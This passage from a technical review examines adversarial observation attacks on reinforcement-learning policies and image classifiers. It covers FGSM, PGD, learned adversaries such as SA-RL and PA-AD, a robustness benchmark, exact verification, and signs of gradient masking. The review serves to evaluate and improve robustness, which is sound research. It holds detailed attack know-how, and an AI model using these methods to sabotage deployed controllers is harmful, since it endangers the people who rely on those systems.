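| 4 layers of 128 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 2.14 ± 1.03 |
| 4 layers of 256 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 2.52 ± 1.58 |
| 6 layers of 256 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 4.59 ± 0.73 |

Jumping World is a grid with obstacles. Its agents receive eight input values, and the navigation robot receives 17. On both tasks, the larger networks had more unsafe inputs, but each figure averages only four agents, and the first three navigation results overlap heavily. Schott and colleagues' survey cites a 2021 study that similarly found that larger models could be less robust and that reducing the capacity of the deeper layers helped.

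Corsi and colleagues changed depth along with width in most of their comparisons, and they did not run a gradient attack. A search found no experiments that run gradient attacks on policies of different widths trained on the same task. The effect of network size alone on the reliability of these attacks therefore appears untested.

### The RoAd-RL benchmark

In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues published results for DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander and highway-v0. They trained one agent for each combination of algorithm and environment, using the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library. Its default networks have two hidden layers. Each layer has 64 ReLU units for DQN, 64 tanh units for PPO and 256 ReLU units for SAC.

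They tested each agent under four attack conditions (no attack, FGSM, PGD and JSMA) and eight defence conditions (no defence and seven defences), which gives 192 combinations. They ran each combination for 40 episodes on each of three random seeds at each of ε = 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. That makes 600 episodes per combination and 115,200 in total.

The score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the same area for the agent without attack or defence. A score of 1 means no loss of return. The table shows the results without a defence.

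| Task | Agent | Best average reward in training | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| highway-v0 | DQN | 19.1 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| highway-v0 | PPO | 28.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| highway-v0 | SAC | 163.5 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

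Averaging over budgets can hide severe damage at the largest one. If Mohan and colleagues computed the area with the usual trapezoidal rule, the return at ε = 0.05 carries a quarter of the weight in the score. The DQN's 0.793 on LunarLander could then mean a normal return at every smaller budget and only 17% of normal at 0.05. The published table also has no error bars, so small differences may be due to chance.

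**DQN on LunarLander.** PGD did less damage than FGSM, probably because its ten steps of ε/10 can leave some inputs short of their limits.

A random start would make this worse. Half the inputs would start on the wrong side of their true values, and ten steps would not take them to the limit on the other side. On a linear score with equal weights, this PGD would achieve only 75% of FGSM's shift on average. The DQN's return fell 15% under PGD and 21% under FGSM, which is close to that ratio, but this could be a coincidence because the return need not fall in proportion to the shift. Steps of ε/4 would let every input cross the whole allowed range.

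A zero gradient at the true observation cannot explain this result. It would stop FGSM completely, but PGD could still find a nonzero gradient from a random start, so PGD would do more damage than FGSM.

PGD did far more damage than FGSM to SAC on LunarLander. Under the benchmark's ℓ2 limit, PGD's perturbation can't be longer than FGSM's, so PGD must have found a better direction. Mohan and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks can exploit the smooth gradients of a continuous policy, but smoothness alone would also help FGSM, because extra steps gain an attacker less when a function is closer to linear.

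The zero gradient at the clean observation might be the reason, if the attack on SAC maximised the action distance and PGD used a random start. Mohan and colleagues' software guide lists the random start as optional, but they do not report whether the benchmark used it or which loss they chose for SAC.

FGSM's score of 0.967 counts slightly against this explanation, because unchanged observations would have given exactly 1.000 if the agent always took its mean action and the episodes used the same seeds. A nonzero gradient that pointed the wrong way, as in the kink and tanh examples, would also fit the result. Recording the size of each perturbation and running PGD with and without a random start would help distinguish these explanations.

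The benchmark has no random-noise attack, which would be a useful comparison when the policy has only eight inputs. Rounding the DQN's inputs to 4 bits as a defence lowered its LunarLander score under FGSM from 0.793 to 0.547, so changes computed without a gradient can do a lot of harm, and random noise might too. But the rounding errors may have been larger than the attack's budget.

### Policies that hardly respond to their input

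On highway-v0, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, without a defence and with each of the six defences in the published results. The simplest explanation is that the agent takes the same action whatever it observes. With the same seeds, the episodes would then be identical under every attack. Mohan and colleagues do not report which actions the agent took, so this is an inference.

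A failed gradient cannot explain these scores, because the defences also change the observation and don't use gradients. The same defences cut the SAC agent's score on highway-v0 to as little as 0.153. A software fault that gave the PPO agent unaltered observations could produce these scores. But a general fault in the PPO code is unlikely, because the PPO agent on LunarLander did respond to the attacks and defences.

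The agent's return does not rule out a constant policy, since a car that always slows down, for example, might avoid most crashes and earn a reasonable reward. Feeding the agent a few thousand varied observations and counting its distinct actions would show whether the policy is constant. If the agent always takes the same action, observation attacks cannot change its behavior, so its score does not measure how strong the attacks are.

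A weak policy can also resist attack without being constant. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, trained agents to direct troops in the strategy game StarCraft II. FGSM sharply reduced the rewards of a well-trained PPO agent, but it did little to an A3C agent that had learned the same scenario poorly. To test whether the training algorithm was responsible, they trained another PPO agent for only 1 million steps instead of about 40 million. This agent's reward was similar to the A3C agent's, and FGSM had little effect on it too.

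These agents observe a 256 by 256 image and 287 other numbers, so small size was not the cause. Dabholkar and colleagues sampled 10,000 random points within ε = 0.1 of one observation and computed the attacker's loss at each. The loss was nearly always close to zero for both weak agents, but not for the well-trained one. They conclude that the weak agents' predictions are flat around the observation, which makes these agents more robust to noise and attacks.

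The samples are weaker evidence about attacks than about noise. By the earlier formula, a gradient step with 65,823 inputs has about 320 times the effect of random sign noise, so random points could easily miss a damaging perturbation. A near-zero cross-entropy could also be a sign of softmax saturation. An attack with the margin loss would help distinguish a saturated policy from one that hardly responds.

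### Checking every perturbation

An evaluator can search the allowed perturbations far more thoroughly on a small input than on an image. Unless part of the gradient is zero, FGSM moves to a corner of the allowed set, where every input has changed by ε. LunarLander has eight inputs and therefore 2⁸ = 256 corners, which an evaluator can test in one batch of 256 observations. If any corner changes the action and FGSM doesn't, FGSM chose the wrong signs.

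A grid search also tests points inside the allowed range, which is necessary in the kink example, where both corners fail. Searching two inputs with 101 values each takes 10,201 network evaluations, while searching eight inputs with only 11 values each would take about 214 million. Only the inputs that the attacker may change need to be searched. Everett and colleagues could sample their pedestrian-avoidance DQN exhaustively because only two of its inputs, the other agent's coordinates, were uncertain.

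A grid can still miss a damaging point between its samples. Interval propagation avoids this by calculating with whole ranges of inputs. In the "cancelling units" example, x ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so 10 max(0, x − 0.4) lies between 0 and 3, and 10 max(0, x − 0.45) lies between 0 and 2.5. Treating the two terms as independent puts the gap between −2.3 and 3.2, which is too wide a range to determine whether the action can change.

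Splitting the range makes the bounds tighter. Between 0.3 and 0.4 the gap is exactly 0.2, and between 0.4 and 0.45 it is at least 0.2. Dividing the rest into four equal pieces gives a lower bound of 0.075 on the gap in each. These six calculations prove that no allowed perturbation changes the action. In the "inactive unit" example, the gradient was also zero and FGSM also left the action unchanged, but a damaging perturbation does exist.

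Corsi and colleagues compared verification by this kind of splitting with ordinary testing on Jumping World agents. In testing, each agent took about 120,000 actions without a collision, but verification found unsafe inputs for all five training seeds, covering between 0.05% and 0.09% of the tested region. When agents started near those inputs, they collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of cases. On the navigation task, starting near unsafe inputs raised the collision rate from 1–2% to 17–23%.

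Inputs that were unsafe for one navigation agent did not raise the collision rates of the others. An evaluator therefore has to check each trained network separately, even when the networks differ only in their random seed.

Exact verification becomes slow as networks grow, because finding exact output bounds for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Everett and colleagues use a faster method that gives a guaranteed but sometimes loose lower bound on each Q-value. For CartPole, this took 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary evaluation of the network. Comparing the bound with the lowest Q-value found by a search shows how far the search could be from the true minimum. In one pedestrian example, the lowest Q-value they found by sampling was 0.3 and the bound was 0.16, so the true minimum lies between the two.

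Exact checks can also cover a whole task if it has few enough states. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained DQNs on tasks whose observations are short lists of whole numbers. If the attacker can change one number by at most 1, there are only three possible observations at each state. They used a model of the task to follow every action these observations could cause and calculate the highest probability of a chosen bad event.

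The table shows how much each attack raised that probability. One attack applied FGSM to a single number, while ordinary FGSM apparently changed the whole observation.

| Task and event | Number changed | ε | Exact worst case | FGSM on that number | Ordinary FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: out of fuel with a passenger | fuel | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: out of fuel with a passenger | vertical position | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
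| Taxi: drives forever with a passenger | "job done" flag | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Stock market: bankruptcy | selling price | 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Collision avoidance: collision | obstacle's position | 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

Ordinary FGSM attacks on the taxi's fuel reading had no effect on the probability of an event that the best attack could make certain. These networks have four layers of 512 units, so a shortage of hidden units did not cause the failure. FGSM pushes the taxi away from its preferred action at every step instead of targeting these events, which may stop the taxi from ever picking up a passenger. The exact attacker can leave the taxi alone until the passenger is on board.

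The comparison with FGSM on a single number is fairer, because both attackers may change the same input. But the exact attacker can still choose when to act and use a change smaller than ε. The gap between 0.25 and 1.00 therefore reflects poor timing and a fixed step size as well as errors in the gradient's direction. Checking each observation separately would isolate the direction errors.

The exact checks took 2 to 65 seconds. In the collision task, the check was faster than the FGSM evaluation, which took 211 seconds. The main limit of exact checking is memory, because the model has to include every state that any allowed perturbation could lead to.

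## Does changing an action lower the return?

It does so only if the new action is worse, and only by as much as it is worse.

The relation is exact if we use true values instead of a network's estimates. Let V(s) be the return that the unattacked policy earns on average from state s. Let Q(s, a) be the average return if the agent takes action a in that state and nobody interferes afterwards. The cost of taking a is then V(s) − Q(s, a). Since Q(s, a) is the average of the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, the cost of step t is on average

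V(sₜ) − rₜ − γV(sₜ₊₁).

The return an agent loses over an attacked episode is the discounted sum of the value it loses at each step. When we add up these amounts, weighting step t by γᵗ, every state value except V(s₀) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves V(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), which is the lost return.

Ignoring the discount, 90 changed actions that each lower the return by 0.1 lower it by 9 in total, which is less than a single changed action that lowers it by 10. Changing an action can also raise the return if the policy was making mistakes, as with the weak spacecraft agent whose return rose under FGSM.

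### What the cross-entropy loss leaves out

Suppose a DQN accurately predicts Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0 for its three actions. The table compares two perturbations of the observation.

| Perturbation | Q-values computed from the altered observation | Probability of the first action | Cross-entropy loss | Action taken | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8, 10.2, 0 | 0.40 | 0.91 | second | 0.1 |
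| 2 | 5, 0, 5.4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | third | 10 |

The environment carries out the action in the true state, so the original Q-values determine how much the return falls. The second perturbation lowers it a hundred times as much as the first, but the two losses are almost equal because −log p₁ depends only on the first action's probability. The loss rises by the same amount whether that probability moves to a harmless action or a disastrous one.

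At a temperature of 1, the original action probabilities are 0.525, 0.475 and 0.00002, so the second action has about 20,000 times the third action's weight in the FGSM gradient. FGSM would therefore push the policy toward the second action, which lowers the return by only 0.1. An evaluator would see a high share of changed actions and almost no drop in return.

Weighting the actions by their Q-values does not fix this on its own. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* derives the exact gradient of the return with respect to a perturbation, in which each action counts in proportion to its Q-value under attack. If the agent sampled its actions from the softmax above, and the attacker left later steps alone, the direction that lowers the return would be

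0.1∇p₂ + 10∇p₃.

A rise in p₃ now counts a hundred times as much as an equal rise in p₂. But the gradient of p₃ is proportional to p₃, which is tiny, so the second action still contributes about 100 times as much to the gradient if the logits have gradients of similar size. The attacker has to target the third action to make the policy choose it.

### Aiming at the worst action

Pattanaik and colleagues took this approach in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*. Their loss is −log p_w, where w is the action with the lowest Q-value, and the attacker moves the observation so as to reduce it. They also replaced FGSM's single step with a search:

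1. Compute the gradient of the loss and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the observation against the gradient by several random distances.
3. For each altered observation, find the action the agent would take and look up its Q-value in the true state.
4. Use the altered observation that leads to the lowest Q-value.

The attacker differentiates the DQN and trains nothing, because the DQN's own Q-values serve as the estimate of harm.

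The attacks ranked the same on CartPole as on MountainCar. This attack did the most damage, followed by random noise checked against the Q-values in the same way, and then the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues. Pattanaik and colleagues present the results as curves and argue that their loss is the better one for reinforcement learning.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. CartPole has only two actions, so making the best action less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely, and so the two losses have gradients in the same direction. The advantage there must come from something else, such as the search over distances or the check in step 3. Plain gradient descent without the check also did worse than the checked noise, which suggests that checking mattered a great deal.

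Sun and colleagues later ran a ten-step version of the worst-action attack against DQNs on seven Atari games. It was weaker than a single own-label FGSM step on six of them. In Pong, the agent's return was 14 under the worst-action attack and −10 under FGSM, and in Boxing the returns were 88 and 53. The worst-action attack was stronger only in RoadRunner, where it left a return of 5,765, compared with 17,012 for FGSM. It was probably weaker in the other games because the perturbation budgets were 0.001 or less. Forcing one particular action takes a larger perturbation than displacing the top action, and an attack that falls short may leave the agent's action unchanged.

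Even when this attack succeeds, it optimizes only one step at a time. Suppose an agent at a junction can turn right and finish with 4 points, or turn left towards a second junction, where one action earns 10 and the other 0. Without an attack, the agent turns left and earns 10. Turning right has the lower Q-value at the first junction, so the worst-action attack makes the agent turn right, which lowers its return from 10 to 4. A better attacker waits until the second junction and changes the action there, which lowers the return to 0.

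Sun and colleagues use small examples of this kind to prove that four common objectives can all fail to find the strongest attack. The objectives are lowering the probability of the best action, raising the probability of the worst, minimising the Q-value, and changing the action distribution as much as possible.

### A bound on the lost return

The 2020 theorem that Zhang and colleagues used to justify the MAD attack connects changed actions to lost return, but very loosely. In full, from any starting state, the strongest attacker cannot reduce the expected return by more than

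2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D.

R is the largest absolute reward for a single step. D is the largest total variation distance between the action distributions for the true and the altered observation, over all states and all allowed perturbations.

In CartPole the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 its discounted return is at most 100. The constant in front of D is 19,802. A DQN always takes its top action, so the distance at any observation is either 0 or 1. If an allowed perturbation changes the action at any observation, D is 1 and the bound on the loss is 19,802, far more than the agent could lose. If no allowed perturbation changes any action, the bound is zero, but the return could not have changed in that case anyway.

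The bound is loose for several reasons. D comes from the most fragile state, which the agent may never visit. The formula assumes that the attacker can do equally well at every step, which contributes a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), or 100. It also assumes that every changed action lowers the return as much as any action could, which contributes another factor of about 100. Swapping the action worth 10 for the one worth 9.9 gives D = 1 but lowers the return by only 0.1.

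The theorem is still a reason to train policies whose actions change little under perturbation, since a small enough D does limit the damage.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* proves a partial converse. If an attacker takes small gradient steps to lower the value directly, the value falls by at least a constant times the KL divergence between the original and perturbed action distributions, as long as that divergence is small. The paper uses this to justify the KL divergence as a substitute for the strongest adversary's objective. But the theorem covers only perturbations chosen to lower the value. A perturbation chosen to maximise the KL divergence, as in the MAD attack, may change the actions without lowering the return.

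### Learning where to aim

Three attacks use training to find out which actions do harm.

**Robust Sarsa** learns the cost of each action by training a new critic on unattacked episodes. For a step with observation s, action a and reward r, followed by observation s′ and action a′, the critic's training loss is

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ × max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first term makes the Q-values consistent with the rewards the policy earned. The second is the smoothness penalty, where â ranges over actions very close to a and λ sets the strength. The critic estimates the return without interference after the current step, so this attack would also turn the agent right at the two junctions.

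**SA-RL**, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains a second agent, the adversary, to choose the perturbations. It treats the victim as part of the environment. The adversary sees the true state and outputs a change to each input, clipped to the budget. The victim acts on the result, and the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward. PPO trains the adversary to maximise its return. The attacker differentiates only the adversary's network, so the attack doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients. Because the adversary's return covers the whole episode, it can learn to wait at the first junction.

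The 2021 paper illustrates this with a grid-world agent that looks up its actions in a table instead of using a neural network. The agent normally walks to a target worth 1 point. The adversary can only change the agent's reported position to a neighbouring cell, but this is enough to lead the agent repeatedly into traps worth −1. The policy is extremely fragile even though it has no gradient for an attack to use.

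SA-RL has to learn one output for each input value, which is hard when the observation is an image. Sun and colleagues found that it had usually learned very little after 5 million frames in the seven Atari games. The DQN's return under this attack was 20 in Pong and 34 in Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 without an attack.

**PA-AD** learns only which action to induce. A network called the "director" picks the target action and is trained on the negative of the victim's reward. For a robot, the director outputs a target torque for each joint. The "actor", an ordinary gradient attack, then pushes the policy towards the target. Sun and colleagues use a single FGSM step for this, but PGD would also work.

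For a stochastic policy with discrete actions, the director outputs a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, but doesn't have to learn how far to shift them. If the action distribution changes at only one state and moves in a straight line away from the original, the policy's value only rises, only falls or stays the same. At least one of the strongest attacks therefore shifts the probabilities as far as the budget allows. The director has to choose at most 18 numbers instead of thousands of pixel values.

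| Attack | What the attacker differentiates | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Own-label FGSM | the policy | nothing |
| Worst action | the policy or its Q-values | nothing beyond the victim's own Q-values |
| Robust Sarsa | a new critic, through the policy | the value of each action when nobody interferes later |
| SA-RL | only the adversary's own network, during training | a perturbation for every state |
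| PA-AD | the policy | which action to induce in every state |

Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect solution to PA-AD's learning problem is a strongest possible attack if the actor also solves its part perfectly. The corresponding result holds for SA-RL. Neither result guarantees that training will find the perfect solution. One FGSM step may also miss the target action for any of the reasons FGSM fails elsewhere.

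### Choosing the moment

An attacker who can alter only a few observations should choose those in states where a wrong action greatly lowers the return. Qu and colleagues showed with a one-pixel attack on Breakout that altering a handful of frames can be enough to lower the return.

It is difficult to recognise when changing an action would greatly lower the return. Kos and Song attacked when the critic's value was high, but a state can have a high value whichever action the agent takes there. Lin and colleagues used the gap between the highest and lowest softmax probabilities, which depends on how close the top actions are as well as on how much return the worst action would lose. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the gap is 0.52 at a temperature of 1, because the top two actions split the probability. With Q-values of 3, 0 and 0, it is 0.86. An attacker with a threshold of 0.6 would therefore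 attack in the second case, where the worst action lowers the expected return by 3, but not in the first, where it lowers it by 10.

Subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest would rank these two states correctly, but it would overstate the danger in states where no allowed perturbation leads to the worst action. A more careful attacker would compute the perturbation, check which action it causes, and apply it only if that action would greatly reduce the expected return.

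Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent over several steps. Zhang and colleagues describe this attack as using a generative model to plan how to lure the agent to a chosen state. The attack accounts for where an action leads, but the quality of the plan depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

SA-RL and PA-AD don't need a separate rule for when to attack, because the SA-RL adversary can output a perturbation close to zero and the PA-AD director can choose the action that the agent would take anyway. But neither method penalizes altering an observation, so training gives the adversary no incentive to attack rarely. An evaluator who wants to know how few perturbations are enough could subtract a small penalty from the adversary's reward each time it perturbs an observation.

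### Gradient-only and learned attacks on the same agents

The 2025 paper *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* ran six attacks on the same PPO agents. The table gives mean returns for ordinary agents over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
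| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 | 4,463 | 5,329 |
| Critic | 2,035 | 4,584 | 3,281 | 4,696 |
| MAD | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| Robust Sarsa | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
| SA-RL | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

MAD needs only the policy's gradient. On Walker2d it lowered the return by 3%, while PA-AD lowered it by 93% within the same budget. The budget therefore allowed ruinous perturbations that MAD did not find. On the other three robots MAD lowered the return substantially, but on each one an adversary trained by reinforcement learning lowered it much more.

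The negative returns come from robots running in the wrong direction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* shows Ant and HalfCheetah agents doing this under SA-RL, whereas under Robust Sarsa they stop moving and still collect a small positive return. An attack that evaluates each step separately can make an agent fail, but making it run the wrong way takes a consistent series of wrong actions.

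Neither SA-RL nor PA-AD is always stronger. SA-RL did more damage here on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while PA-AD did more on Walker2d and Ant. Sun and colleagues had found the opposite on Hopper, where the return was 160 under PA-AD and 636 under SA-RL.

The same 2025 paper also reports attacks on agents trained to resist perturbations. Including the ordinary agents, it covers five training methods on four robots, for a total of 20 agents. PA-AD was the strongest attack on ten of them, SA-RL on seven and Robust Sarsa on three. Random noise, the critic attack and MAD were never the strongest.

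In one of its three wins, against a Hopper agent trained with the WocaR defence, Robust Sarsa reduced the return to 1,171, compared with 1,452 for SA-RL and 2,124 for PA-AD. An optimal adversary would have reduced the return at least as much as Robust Sarsa did, so both learned adversaries fell short of the optimum that their theorems describe.

### What a learned attacker costs

The main objection to these attacks is the amount of training they need. FGSM takes one backward pass per observation, but to attack a DQN, Sun and colleagues trained each adversary for 5 million frames, almost as many as the 6 million they had used to train the DQN itself. On the robots, training one adversary took between 1.4 and 4.9 hours on a single graphics card, and evaluators often have to train many to find a strong one. Each adversary fits only one victim policy, so a new policy needs a new adversary.

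The attacker also needs to run the victim in an environment for millions of steps and see its rewards, which someone tampering with a deployed robot's sensors is unlikely to be able to do. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PA-AD needs access to the victim's network as well, and argue that it therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

Recent work shows that an attacker can sometimes manage with much less. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attack controllers trained to respect safety limits, using only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour as information about the victim. From these and 12,000 steps in their own copy of the task, they train three networks:

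- a substitute policy;
- a model that predicts the next observation;
- a score that separates the recorded safe observations from those of the attacker's own agent.

At each step, the attacker runs 25 rounds of PGD to search for a perturbation that makes the substitute's action lead to a high score. The attacker differentiates only these three networks and never queries the victim.

Fan and colleagues tested this attack on five simulated driving and drone tasks, at three budgets each. In 12 of the 15 combinations, it caused more safety violations than any other attack with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also beat attacks that used the victim's own reward and cost critics. The attack still needs a simulator of the task, and it aims to cause safety violations rather than lower the return.

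The return is a poor measure of harm for such attacks, as the fast-driving car showed. Fan and colleagues note that the total safety cost can also mislead, because it is the number of violations per step multiplied by the episode length. An attack that crashes the vehicle early may produce a lower total than one that lets it drive badly to the end. The researchers therefore also report the rate of violations per step and how often episodes end early.

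An evaluator usually has both the network and the simulator, but compute is a real constraint. Any attack that ruins the policy, even a single FGSM step, is enough to show that the policy is fragile, without training an adversary. If an attack that uses little compute fails, however, the result is only an upper limit on robustness. On Walker2d, the return under MAD was 4,507, so the worst-case return could be no higher than that. PA-AD then lowered this limit to 336, and a better-trained adversary might lower it further.

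## How can a robust policy be told from a failed attack?

When an attack leaves the return high, either no perturbation within the budget would do much harm, or the attack failed to find one that would. The return is the same in both cases, so we need other measurements to tell them apart.

Gradient masking is a common reason for missing a perturbation: damaging perturbations exist, but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They describe three causes:

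- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because of a step that has no useful derivative or because of numerical error. Floating-point failure in the softmax is one example.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that add randomness, so that a gradient from one random draw can mislead the attack.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise in very deep computations.

An attacker can often repair these gradients. If a defence rounds the inputs, as one in the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues does, the attacker can keep the rounding on the forward pass and ignore it on the backward pass. If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

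Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the percentage classified correctly with a budget of 8/255. SPSA estimates slopes from the network's outputs at random nearby points, without using the network's gradient. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's ensemble of three gradient attacks and one gradient-free attack.

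| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On FGSM perturbations of 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| On PGD perturbations of 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

The network trained on FGSM perturbations did better under FGSM than without an attack, yet PGD fooled it on every image. Its loss rises sharply close to each image and then falls again, so FGSM's single long step overshoots the peak. The network trained on PGD perturbations has some real robustness, and the strongest attack causes few errors beyond those PGD found. With Feature Scatter, the results of the first three attacks differ by at most five points, but AutoAttack causes errors on about another 28% of the images. Similar results from several attacks can therefore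 all overestimate a network's robustness.

### Signs of masking and their innocent explanations

Athalye and colleagues list behaviours that suggest gradient masking. Applying each one to a policy takes some care, because the evaluator usually measures return instead of classification errors.

If FGSM does more damage than PGD, PGD may have become stuck, since it can reach any perturbation that FGSM can, and Mohan and colleagues note that iterative attacks often do better in reinforcement learning. But PGD's steps may also have been too short to reach the edge of the budget, or PGD may have raised the loss further than FGSM while causing less harmful mistakes. If there were only a few episodes, the difference may be chance. Comparing the losses that the two attacks reach at the same observations helps to separate these cases. If PGD reaches the higher loss, its optimization is working, and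 the problem is that the loss is a poor measure of harm.

A transferred or gradient-free attack that beats a direct one is stronger evidence that the direct attack failed, because an attacker with the victim's weights could have used the same perturbation. The evaluator first has to check that both attacks used the same norm, budget and input range, and has to compare them one observation at a time. Over a whole episode, an adversary such as SA-RL may win because it chooses better moments to attack, even if the victim's gradients are useful. On a policy with only two or four inputs, random noise can do well just because there are few directions to try.

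Masking and robustness can also occur together. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high accuracy under direct attacks, combined with only fair accuracy under black-box attacks, as a sign of both.

If an attack with a very large perturbation budget does no harm to a classifier, that suggests the attack has failed, because an attacker with no limit could turn every image into the same grey square. A policy, however, may keep its return under a working attack because it ignores its input or because most of the wrong actions are harmless. To estimate how much damage to expect, an evaluator can save observations from normal episodes and then, at each step of a test episode, show the agent whichever saved observation makes it take the action with the lowest estimated Q-value in the true state. An attacker with no limit could do the same, so an unlimited attack has failed if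 it leaves the agent with a much higher return than this test does.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove a network is robust. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checks for them in a typical way. Its classifier scored 76.31% under one PGD step, 43.65% under 20 steps and 59.17% under a transferred attack. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 64/255 reduced the score to zero, and random sampling found nothing PGD had missed. The paper concludes that its method doesn't mask gradients. However, its sampling test used only 100 points per image, while Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

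Even thorough tests can miss a problem. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that show none of the signs, although earlier attacks had made them look more robust than they were. One term of the attacker's loss outweighs another and pulls the attack in a poor direction, even though the gradients are neither missing nor random. Similarly, at observation A with a high temperature, the third action draws the attack away from the runner-up.

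Gomes also proposes measuring how closely the FGSM and PGD perturbations align by taking the cosine of the angle between them. At a budget of 8/255, the cosine was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD perturbations, 0.07 for the one trained on FGSM perturbations, and 0.06 for the ordinary network, which PGD fooled every time. A low value is therefore a reason not to trust FGSM, but it doesn't show whether the network is robust. Gomes recommends comparing the value with that of a robust network of the same architecture.

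### Image classifiers trained by policy gradient

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) shows how large a false gain in robustness can be. The researchers trained image classifiers as policies that make a single decision. The image is the observation, the class is the action, and the reward is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes rewarded actions more probable. Half the time, they picked a class uniformly at random instead of sampling from the network's probabilities.

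The table compares these classifiers with ones trained on labels in the usual supervised way. All are six-layer convolutional networks, and the numbers are accuracies in percent. ImageNet-100 is a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

| Images | Supervised, no attack | Policy gradient, no attack | Supervised, PGD | Policy gradient, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.74 | 88.50 | 5.00 | 55.77 |
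| CIFAR-100 | 64.75 | 59.80 | 2.53 | 13.06 |
| ImageNet-100 | 57.64 | 55.60 | 5.72 | 18.04 |

PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3 within an ℓ2 limit of 7, which on CIFAR-10 is enough to change all 3,072 input values by about 32 grey levels each. During the attack, the gradient's length was about 0.1 for the policy-gradient network and 0.6 for the supervised one. The cosine between consecutive gradients was about −0.2 for the policy-gradient network, so its successive steps partly undid each other, and 0.8 for the supervised one.

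Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from failed attacks rather than robustness. When Zou and colleagues computed perturbations on the supervised network and applied them to the policy-gradient network, its accuracy fell to 8.29%. Direct PGD had therefore missed a damaging perturbation for at least 47% of the images.

Their results for different norms support the same conclusion. PGD using sign steps with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 reduced the policy-gradient network's accuracy to 4.18%. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation within that limit has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.48. Yet accuracy remained at 65.52% under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 3.5, which allows all of those perturbations.

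Zou and colleagues blame both the small gradients and their unstable direction. Small gradients are an unlikely cause, because their ℓ2 attack divides each gradient by its length. This should give a full-sized step unless the gradient is so small that the software's guard against division by zero shortens the step. Unstable directions are more plausible, and steps of 0.3 may have been too long for a loss that curves sharply. Repeating the attack with shorter steps and rescaled logits would test both possibilities.

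The attack also seems to have been weak in general. It left an ordinary ResNet-18 with 46.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the PGD attack that Gomes used reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy to zero with perturbations at most a quarter as long.

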